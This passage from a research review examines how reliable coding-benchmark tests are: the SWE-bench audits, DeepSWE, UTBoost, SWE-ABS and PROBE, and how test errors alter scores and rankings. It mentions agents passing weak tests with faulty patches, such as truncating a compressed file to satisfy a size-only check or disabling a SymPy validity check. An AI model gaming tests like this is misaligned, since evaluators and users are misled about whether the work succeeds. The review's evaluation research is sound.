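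CodeContests creates tests mostly by altering existing inputs, while the other suites rely on models to different degrees. On problems with only one right output, all five suites accept at least 95% of correct solutions, and their main weakness is accepting wrong ones. Lu and colleagues found the reverse, with most suites rejecting wrong patches well but also rejecting correct ones far too often.

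CodeContests++ is CodeContests+ with additional tests by CodeHacker, an agent that imitates hacking in programming contests, where one contestant finds an input that makes another's program fail. CodeHacker reads a faulty submission, runs small experiments on it and writes an input that should break it. A trusted solution supplies the expected output. About 0.4% of submissions used a shortcut called rolling hashes. For these, a special module looked for two different texts that the program would treat as the same, and it broke every submission.

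These tests raised the rejection rate with almost no increase in false rejections. On problems with more than one correct output, Shi and colleagues first corrected the validators and checkers, which raised the acceptance rate from 95.34% to 96.62% and the rejection rate from 82.18% to 84.04%. Adding the hacks raised the rejection rate further, to 96.05%, and lowered the acceptance rate by 0.24 points.

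They interpret the small drop in acceptance as a further improvement, arguing that the hacks exposed real bugs in submissions labeled "correct". That is plausible, since contest experts inspected 600 of the hacks and found all of them valid. But a mistaken test would also lower the acceptance rate, so the drop alone doesn't show an improvement.

The table makes all five suites look slightly better than they are. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs and used their own corrected checkers for every suite, and people had to repair the validator or checker in up to 5% of cases. CodeContests++ may have a further advantage because CodeHacker designed the suite's tests to break submissions that CodeContests+ had wrongly accepted. If the same submissions count towards the rejection rate, the 96% partly measures success on faults that the agent had already seen.

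### Why are the results so different?

The studies differ in what the test writer had to work with. (In the first row, "correct accepted" means the share of suites that passed the developers' code.)

| Study | What the test writer had | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta | A specification | 30–56% | 13–84% |
| Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | An issue and the old code | 50% | 89% |
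| Wang and colleagues | The vulnerable code, public reports about the vulnerability, and the fix to run tests against | 97% | 99% |
| Shi and colleagues, CodeContests++ | The problem, faulty submissions, and a trusted solution that supplied the outputs | 96% | 96% |

Acceptance rates were high when a correct solution was available to supply or check the expected results, and low when it wasn't. Faulty solutions also help by showing the test writer which mistakes to look for.

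The tasks also differ in how completely they specify correct behavior. A contest problem defines the correct output for every valid input. A security requirement can be almost as definite, because a test only has to check that an attack has no effect. An issue in a software project usually describes one problem without specifying error messages, ordering or how to handle unusual inputs.

These two explanations are inferences from comparing separate studies, which used different models, prompts and labels. The studies with a trusted solution also had more definite tasks, so it's unclear from comparing them how much each factor contributes. To separate the two factors, researchers would need to have one model write tests for the same project tasks with and without the reference solution.

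The best direct evidence about the first explanation comes from Zhang and colleagues' contest experiment, which compared solutions' pass rates on the models' own tests and on the official ones. The gap was much larger when the model wrote the expected outputs than when the official solution supplied them. The problems were the same, so the source of the expected outputs must have mattered. The experiment used older models and problems with definite answers, so the effect could be smaller or larger in software projects.

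Lu and colleagues have weaker evidence from training. They fine-tuned two versions of a small model on examples of test writing, changing only how they selected the examples. For the first, they chose tests that gave the right result on the old code and the reference solution. For the second, the tests also had to judge many other patches correctly. The second version accepted more correct patches (50.27% compared with 43.98%) and rejected more wrong ones (64.37% compared with 59.00%). Other people's solutions therefore seem to provide information that a single reference solution doesn't, although the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

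Access to a correct solution can also make tests less fair. The developers in Wang and colleagues' study knew their own fix, and most of their tests' false rejections occurred because the tests required details of that fix. The agent that wrote the generated tests could run the fix too, but its instructions were to check the effect of the attack and allow anything that could vary between correct solutions. A model that based its tests only on what the Keras fix does would have required the same error message as the developers' test.

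## How reliable are developer-written tests as a yardstick?

Studies that compare two test suites often treat the results of the developer-written tests as ground truth. But in AuraForge, the developers' security tests rejected one in six secure solutions, so the ground truth in other studies may also be unreliable. Audits of ordinary benchmark tasks have found many developer-written tests that reject correct solutions, and fewer that accept wrong ones.

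### Tests for one particular change

Programmers who add tests to a pull request know the names of the new functions, the wording of the messages and any other bugs they fixed along the way, and their tests can depend on all of this.

In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user of the code checker Pylint wanted its diagrams of Python classes to show the types given in type hints, such as the `str` in `a: str`. The developers added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, Python can't load the test file and the solution fails. OpenAI reports that many valid solutions fail this way.

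Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, has tests for bugs that its description doesn't mention. The pull request fixed three bugs in `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three. The description mentions only that the function leaves out the solution 0 when a is a multiple of the modulus. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

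Sometimes the hidden requirement is a single value. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a Django task in which a date field on a web form crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The only request in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the field returns exactly the text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would also stop the crash but fail the test.

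Developers' tests can also leave the requested behaviour unchecked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that adds a cache to the software project Flipt. The tests cover only what happens when the cache runs into an error, so a model could pass with a cache that never stores or finds anything. This gap may never have troubled Flipt's developers, who had a working cache, but it makes the tests nearly useless for grading a cache written by someone else.

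### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. By early 2026, progress on these had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy example. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

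The 59.4% applies only to this sample. Unfair tests make models fail, so they are overrepresented in a sample of tasks that models fail. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because o3 may have consistently passed some tasks whose tests were too weak, and a sample chosen for failures would miss most of those.

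Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A model that saw the project's later code or release notes in training has an advantage on tests like this. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

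That recommendation lasted until July. For its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI began with an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed those 286:

- Coding agents investigated each task several times inside the project's code, where they could run tests and look up the project's conventions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
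- Five experienced engineers judged each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews support each other less than the similar percentages suggest. Both covered the same 286 tasks, so neither could find a broken task that the filter had missed. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. The reviews disagreed about the kind of flaw, too. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

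Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Weak tests are easy to pass, and models can sometimes guess or remember the detail that an unfair test requires.

Scale AI, which supplies data for AI training, and the AI developer Reflection AI published a repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026. Dan and colleagues report that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This share is much larger than OpenAI's, but it includes 247 tasks whose main defect was in the grading setup. For example, some lists of required tests named a whole file, so an unrelated failure in that file counted against a correct patch. Excluding these and another 21 tasks in a miscellaneous group leaves 212 (29% of the benchmark) with a fault in the instructions or the tests, which is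 close to OpenAI's estimate. In 141 of the 212, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state.

The team almost never edited a test. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions had left out, engineers added a sentence about it to the instructions. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, models reported an application as "Sample.app" but the test expected "Sample", so engineers added that ".app" should be removed. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to write a solution from the revised instructions and pass the hidden tests. Some tests depended on how the reference solution was written, and the instructions couldn't explain them without giving the solution away, so the team discarded those tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Many developer-written tests can therefore grade solutions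 fairly once the instructions state what they check.

### How many tests are too strict?

OpenAI's human reviewers looked only at tasks that already seemed suspicious. Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate every public task in both benchmarks. Each model read the task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models thought some reasonable correct fix would fail.

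Aggarwal and Hu tested this on 206 tasks whose status was already known. The models flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviews had found too strict, and 4% of those that reviewers had approved and nearly all leading agents had solved. These were clear cases, so the models probably make more mistakes on borderline ones. Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

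The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Strict tests would produce such a gap, but so would judges who tended to flag difficult tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements in question, and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the requested change. Of these patches, 61% passed the looser tests.

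Some of these patches are incorrect, because loosening any test lets more solutions through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. In four of the five tasks that produced most of those passes, the patches they inspected handled the reported case but missed a closely related one. One loosened Pylint test would accept a wrong file path as long as it contained the project's name. The researchers therefore treat the 61% as an upper limit on the share of these patches that the original tests wrongly rejected.

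*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required stronger evidence in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. It counted a task's tests as too strict only if models produced an alternative fix, judged it valid, and showed that the tests rejected it. They did so for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%, although Claude and GPT models disagreed about 128 of these. One rejected fix was enough for a task to count, so SWE-Gym's tests could reject fewer than half of all correct solutions if most programmers choose the option that the tests expect.

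### Wrong patches that pass

To save effort, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss failures in the rest of the project's suite. This weakness has little to do with how well developers write tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured its effect by running all of each project's tests on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three coding agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference solution passed, which lowered the agents' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

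In one case, an agent changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor. Its patch passed the tests selected for the benchmark, but Django's existing decoding function could no longer read the encoded data. The developers had already written a test that catches this fault, but it was in another file and the benchmark didn't run it.

Even a full suite misses some faults, so the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for the ones it missed. It had GPT-4o-mini compare a passing patch with the reference solution and write tests that would pass on one and fail on the other. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

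A difference may be harmless, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a SymPy bug that raised an error about imaginary coordinates for points that had none. The agent switched off the check in the affected mode, which removed the false error but also made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

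From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, and that this inflated resolve rates by 6.2 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 6.4). The estimate counts only patches that were certainly wrong, so the 51 undecided cases could raise it considerably. Those cases also show how often a careful reader can't determine the correct behaviour from an issue, even with the reference solution.

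### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can do what the issue asks and still be one that no project would want. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest review patches for their own projects. They judged 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

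The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before, and approved only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptance, so most of the rejected ones needed little more work. Some of the rejections probably reflect taste, and a project's standards may also have changed since it merged the patch.

METR corrected for it by dividing the models' approval rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would approve a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The models scored 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests before this correction, and still 24.2 points lower after it.

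This gap is much larger than the 6.2 points that Wang and colleagues found, mainly because maintainers judge more than correctness. They could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, but also for wordy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Tests of behaviour can't detect the last two. The gap is therefore a better measure of how useful the patches would be in practice than of how often the tests were wrong. All of the models are now old, and the comparison with people is uneven because the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually get to revise a patch after a reviewer's comments.

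METR found very few false rejections, which seems to contradict OpenAI. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. With so few issues, the true share could plausibly be almost 20%. The studies also used different standards: OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a working solution, while METR counted a false rejection only if a maintainer would have merged the patch, so a patch that worked but had clumsy code didn't count. The older models' failed patches may also have been wrong more often than those of current models.

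### Tests written for grading

Benchmark builders who distrust both pull-request tests and model-generated tests can commission tests from people. The company Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, a benchmark it released in May 2026. Datacurve wrote 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages, along with the reference solutions and tests. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the tests accept any solution that behaves as the prompt describes, whatever names or structure its code uses. The reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro.

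Datacurve also compared the two benchmarks' tests. As VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes it, the company drew 30 random tasks from each and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, which makes about 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each solution really worked. On SWE-bench Pro, the tests accepted wrong solutions "8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones "24% of the time". For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. (Datacurve's own short summary gives 8% and 25% for SWE-bench Pro.)

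VentureBeat's figures almost certainly mean that the tests passed a wrong solution in 8.5% of all reviewed attempts and failed a correct one in 24%. *DeepSWE*, a summary on the website EarlyTerms, puts the total at roughly one-third of the reviewed attempts, which fits the sum of the two figures, 32.5%. VentureBeat's wording suggests that the tests passed 8.5% of the wrong solutions and failed 24% of the correct ones, but then the overall error rate would lie between 8.5% and 24%.

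The difference matters because the error rates for correct and wrong solutions are then higher than the published figures. Suppose SWE-bench Pro's tests passed half of all attempts. Correct solutions would make up 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5% of attempts, and the tests would have rejected 24 / 65.5, or 37%, of them. They would have accepted 8.5 / 34.5, or 25%, of the wrong solutions.

Datacurve built one of the two benchmarks, so it has an interest in this comparison. The choice of judge is another weakness, because a model that reads a patch and finds it convincing may overlook the fault that made the tests fail, and each such mistake would count as a false rejection. But the judge agreed with DeepSWE's tests in nearly 99% of attempts, so it can't have been approving patches at random. The high figure for SWE-bench Pro also fits the audits by OpenAI and Dan and colleagues, which found many tests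 with unstated requirements.

### Independent checks of DeepSWE

A few days after the release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran every reference solution through its own tests. At first all 113 failed because Kim's setup was missing a component. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a faulty task, an unreliable test or a later change in other software, but Kim didn't determine which. Kim also found no published record that Datacurve had run this check. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish such records, including the hidden requirements that its tests assume.

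In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed unreliable tests from some tasks and repaired problems with outside packages. Most scores moved by only a few points. A statistical analysis on Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page also suggests that the scores are consistent. It assigns each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and from these it predicts held-out passes and failures fairly well. But the results would be just as predictable if the tests always rejected the same correct solutions.

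In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong solutions that had passed DeepSWE's tests. For each passing solution, an agent running GPT-5.5 listed the prompt's requirements, looked for any that the solution might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted against a solution only if the reference solution passed it, the solution being checked failed it, and a second agent agreed that the prompt required the behaviour.

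One task asks for assignments to slices of a list, including slices in reverse order. GPT-5.5's solution copied the values one at a time, which works when the two lists are separate, the only case the official tests cover. But if a program assigns a list to its own reverse, the code reads values it has just overwritten, and [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. In another task, the official test compared only the sizes of two compressed files. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by cutting off the end of its file, which made the file smaller but impossible to decompress.

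Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the 2,848 solutions that had passed DeepSWE's tests. They rejected 29.2% of passing solutions on SWE-bench Pro and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The figure for Verified is close to what Wang and colleagues had estimated for much older agents. For DeepSWE, the result is very different from Datacurve's own, as the shares of all attempts show:

| Share of all attempts | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
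|---|---|---|
| Wrong but accepted, according to Datacurve | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Wrong but accepted, according to Yao and colleagues | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct but rejected, according to Datacurve | 24% | 1.1% |

The table can't show which benchmark has the better tests, because the solutions came from different sets of models and were judged differently. Datacurve's judge decided whether a solution solved the problem, while Yao and colleagues' agents searched for any violated requirement, even on unusual inputs. DeepSWE's tasks are also several times larger, so each solution can go wrong in more places, and one confirmed violation was enough to reject it.

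The 43.5% also depends on how a model interprets the prompts. In a less intensive version of the audit, Yao and colleagues reused each confirmed test on all the other solutions to the same task. It rejected 64% of the passing DeepSWE solutions, but only about half of those rejections matched the full audit. They attribute the disagreement mainly to prompts that leave it unclear whether a behaviour is required, although people wrote these prompts specifically for grading. Even so, a large part of the 43.5% would have to be wrong for the result to come close to Datacurve's.

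Yao and colleagues examined only solutions that had passed, so they couldn't tell how often DeepSWE's tests reject correct ones. Datacurve reports that DeepSWE's largest advantage over SWE-bench Pro is in this rate, but no independent audit appears to have checked the claim.

SWEPatchTest used DeepSWE's tests to decide which patches were correct, so doubts about those tests also affect its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol's generated suites accepted only 34.26% of the patches labeled correct. If 43.5% of those patches were actually wrong, the suites accepted at most about 61% (34.26 / 56.5) of the truly correct ones, and that upper limit assumes they rejected every wrong patch.

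## What happens to scores and rankings when the tests change?

Developer-written and generated tests make errors at different rates, so switching from one to the other changes models' scores even if the models' answers stay the same. The ranking may also change, depending mostly on whether the tests make the same errors for every model.

### From error rates to scores

Let p be the share of tasks that a model really solves. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong solutions that the tests pass, and r the false-rejection rate, the share of correct solutions that they fail. The observed pass rate is then

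p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − r)

Suppose a is 5% and r is 20%. A model that solves 60% of tasks scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 50%, and a model that solves 50% scores 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 42.5%. The better model still leads, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. Each score equals a + p × (1 − a − r), so if a and r are the same for all models, every gap is multiplied by 1 − a − r, which is 0.75 here. The ranking then stays the same as long as a + r is less than 1.

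The ranking can reverse if the error rates differ between models. If the tests reject only 2% of the second model's correct solutions, it scores 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 51.5% and overtakes the better model. The two models would tie if the tests rejected 5%.

Adding tests to an existing suite can only lower a and raise r, so a model's score falls by

(1 − p) × (decrease in a) + p × (increase in r)

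Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks but scores 70%, because the tests accept all its correct solutions and a quarter of its wrong ones. New tests accept only 5% of the wrong solutions but also reject 5% of the correct ones, so the score drops to 59%. Of the 11 points lost, 8 come from wrong solutions and 3 from correct ones. Finding this split requires examining the rejected solutions, so a large drop in the score doesn't by itself prove that the new tests are better.

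### Early additions to standalone problems

AlphaCode was an early system for solving programming contest problems. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, built the CodeContests dataset for it and added tests by mutating existing inputs without a language model, for example by increasing a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12.4 to 203.7.

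Li and colleagues then inspected one passing model-written solution for each of 50 problems. With the original tests, 62% of these solutions were wrong, compared with 4% (2 out of 50) in the final dataset. The new tests were not the only reason for this drop, because the team had also removed problems that still had fewer than five such tests or whose tests all had the same answer. Another 42% of the solutions in the final dataset were correct but too slow for the contest.

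The 62% is the share of passing solutions that were wrong, which can be high even if the false-acceptance rate, a, is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the tests pass all 10 along with 16 of the 990 wrong ones. The false-acceptance rate is only 1.6%, but 16 of the 26 passing solutions, or 62%, are wrong. This effect was extreme for AlphaCode's tests because the model made a million attempts at each problem.

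*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) reports that EvalPlus's larger test suites for HumanEval lowered models' scores by 19.3% to 28.9%. Those models are long out of date, but the result showed that a popular benchmark could substantially overstate models' abilities.

### UTBoost: new tests and a corrected log reader

A new test for SWE-bench has to fit into a large project and import the right parts of it, so altering existing inputs isn't enough. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o read the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the project. The model chose a file, then a function or class, then the lines where a new test belonged, and then wrote the test. The researchers sampled 61 versions for each task.

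UTBoost ran the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the benchmark. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the test and the patch to decide whether the original tests had missed a fault. This human review was UTBoost's main protection against rejecting valid alternative solutions.

In one task, the curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a charting library, had to handle missing data. The developers' test removed the x and y values from the same rows, while a generated test removed only an x value. One agent's code dropped missing values from x and y separately. On the generated test, this left two lists of different lengths and caused an error.

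Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. When a log entry ran over two lines, the program could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. They corrected this and regraded the patches on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks:

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches found with generated tests | 170 | 92 |
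| Wrong patches found with the corrected log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches found in total, without double counting | 176 | 169 |
| Agents that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

On SWE-bench Verified, only the corrected log reader exposed 77 of the 169 wrong patches, so generated tests explain just part of the changes in rank. The changes at the top were small. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and another agent, devlo, fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied for first place.

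### SWE-ABS: program slicing and mutant patches

UTBoost's tests found missed faults in only 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by UTBoost's lead researcher and a largely different team, applied a more aggressive method to all 500. GPT-5 writes additional tests based on the issue, the reference solution and the developers' tests. It then reviews these tests and loosens requirements that the issue doesn't justify, such as an exact error message or a fixed order.

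The next step uses program slicing, which finds the lines that can affect a changed line or that it can affect. Suppose a patch corrects the third line of this part of `parse_date`:

```python
year, month, day = map(int, text.split("-"))
days = 30 if month in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31
leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
if month == 2:
    days = 29 if leap else 28
valid = day <= days
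```

The backward slice contains the first line, which supplies `year`. The forward slice contains the line that uses `leap` to set the length of February, and then the last line, which uses `days`. The second line is in neither slice because it doesn't supply a value to the corrected line or use one from it. SWE-ABS measures which lines in the slices the tests run and prompts GPT-5 to write tests that run the rest. For example, if no test uses a February date, GPT-5 has to add one that does. To keep the slices small, SWE-ABS limits them to the function or class that the patch changed, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project.

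In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two mutant patches per task that should be subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. A majority vote of three model judgements determines whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference solution. If a wrong mutant passes all the current tests, GPT-5 writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference solution passes.

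For example, one task required the astronomy library Astropy to read commands in a certain file format, including the marker "NO" for missing data, regardless of capitalization. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the developers' tests because they never used mixed case, although a test with "No" would catch it.

The mutants contributed much more than the slicing. GPT-5's first tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised that number to 198, and adding tests based on mutants raised it to 251. This fits the earlier evidence that tests need to check a line's result, not just run the line.

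### How well does SWE-ABS protect correct alternatives?

Mutants also help SWE-ABS find tests that are too strict. If the judges consider a mutant equivalent to the reference solution but it fails a test, GPT-5 loosens the test. However, the mutants are meant to be wrong, so any correct ones are accidents. In a published example from the plotting library Matplotlib, the mutant differed from the reference solution only in a missing comment. Such a patch runs the same code, so it can't show whether the tests would accept a different approach.

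Loosening the checks on error messages has limits too. One of GPT-5's first tests for another Astropy task required an exact sentence. The revised test accepts other sentences, but only if they contain the words "expected", "found" and "first column", so a clear message without them would still fail.

Yu and colleagues therefore inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks still had tests tied to the reference solution. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display a certain kind of value. The developers' fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test made this a requirement. The researchers corrected the tests by hand before publishing their main results:

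| | All 500 tasks, after correction | Without the 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the new tests rejected a patch | 251 | 206 |
| Patches rejected, of 11,041 that had passed | 2,184 (19.8%) | 1,683 (15.2%) |
| Average fall in an agent's score | 14.56 points | 11.22 points |
| Agents that changed rank, of 30 | 30 | 25 |

Some of the corrected tests may still be too strict. They rejected at least one patch in 45 of the 53 corrected tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 tasks (46%). The difference could also arise because the developer-written tests for those 53 tasks were unusually weak.

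The researchers also classified the errors in 100 rejected patches, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Some patches were clearly wrong. Django's "Save as new" button should have required only permission to add objects, but one agent also required permission to change them. Other rejections are more debatable, such as those for a Django task that asked for a new way of passing a database password to another program. The new tests reject 25 patches that fail when the password is a number instead of text, although the request, as the researchers summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords. The classification had no category for correct patches, so it can't show how many of the 100 rejections were mistaken.

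### Why one ranking changed and another barely moved

With SWE-ABS's tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and it dropped to fifth place, while another agent moved from second place to first with 65.4%. Yu and colleagues compared the old and new rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They report a correlation of 0.82 in the main text and 0.79 in an appendix. The ranks they list give a value close to 0.82.

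The 30 agents were already hard to rank, with original scores between 70.4% and 78.8%. On 500 tasks, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of tasks alone. If the new tests change two agents' scores by even modestly different amounts, one of them can move several places in the ranking.

By contrast, rankings changed little in a second set of results from the same paper. It covers 29 models that all used the same simple agent, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. Only 12 changed rank, none by more than three places, and the correlation calculated from the listed ranks is 0.99. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed first even though its score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%.

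Even here, the error rates can't have been equal across models. Llama 4 Scout lost 2.4 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 16.4. If the old tests had accepted the same share of every model's wrong solutions, and the new tests had corrected only those false acceptances, the weakest models would have lost the most points, because most of their solutions are wrong. A strong model's wrong patches are probably closer to correct, so weak tests accept more of them. The new tests may also reject some correct patches, which would affect strong models more because they write more correct ones. The ranking stayed the same because most models' scores were far enough apart.

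### PROBE: finding the gap before writing the test

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also used faulty versions of the reference solution, but made them before writing any tests. Their system, PROBE, applies 32 fixed kinds of edit, such as reversing a condition, and asks GPT-5-mini for changes that are less mechanical. If a faulty version passes the developers' tests, those tests don't check for its fault, so GPT-5-mini writes one that does.

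At least one such version passed the developers' tests in 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%). This figure doesn't measure how many tasks accept mistakes that agents actually make, and some of the versions may have been acceptable alternatives. PROBE produced usable tests for only 211 tasks.

PROBE keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and at least one faulty version fails it. Tests may use only the project's public functions. PROBE also rewrites the reference solution without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discards tests that fail on the rewritten code. Finally, GPT-5-mini screens out tests that seem tied to the reference solution. The last two checks removed 302 of 1,316 tests.

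The rewrites are good at exposing tests that depend on the code's structure, but they preserve every result, including arbitrary ones. If `parse_date` returns the error "no such day", its rewritten copies do too. A test that requires those exact words would accept all of them and still reject a correct parser that uses a different message. Only the model's final screening could catch such a test.

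For the ten leading agents, PROBE's tests rejected 329 patches that had passed and lowered scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points, an average of 6.6. In three complete runs, the number of rejected patches ranged from 312 to 353. Two authors examined 66 of the 329 and reported that all were invalid, although the paper mentions one ambiguous case elsewhere. In one scikit-learn task, the new inputs reveal whether a program rounds a number or cuts off its decimals, which the old inputs did not. Such a test is fair only if the issue makes clear which result is right.

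Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost with GPT-5-mini on the same patches. It rejected 129, only 14 of which were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. They argue that the two methods find different faults, which is possible. However, the ten agents had about 3,850 passing patches in total, so rejecting the same numbers of patches at random would produce an overlap of about 11. The overlap therefore does little to confirm either method's rejections.

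### Do the new tests agree on the ranking?

PROBE and SWE-ABS disagree about how many accepted patches are wrong. PROBE rejected 8.5% of the patches it examined, close to the 7.6% and 11.0% in two earlier audits of SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-ABS rejected 19.8%. Eight agents appear in both studies:

| Agent | Original score | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
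| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| Warp | 75.8% | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| TRAE | 75.2% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 67.8% | 60.4% |

(The PROBE study gives Warp's original score as 75.6%.)

The two sets of tests produce surprisingly similar rankings. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code is first on one set and fourth on the other, but the remaining seven agents come in the same order on both, except that EPAM and Warp tie on PROBE's tests. On both sets, Atlassian's agent falls below EPAM, Warp and ACoder, and TRAE comes last. Random mistakes in the new tests would be unlikely to produce this agreement.

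A shared bias could produce this result, though. In both studies, an OpenAI model wrote the tests with access to the reference solution. If those tests are more likely to pass patches that resemble the reference solution, agents that tend to write such patches would rank higher in both studies.

### Do generated tests favour the family that wrote them?

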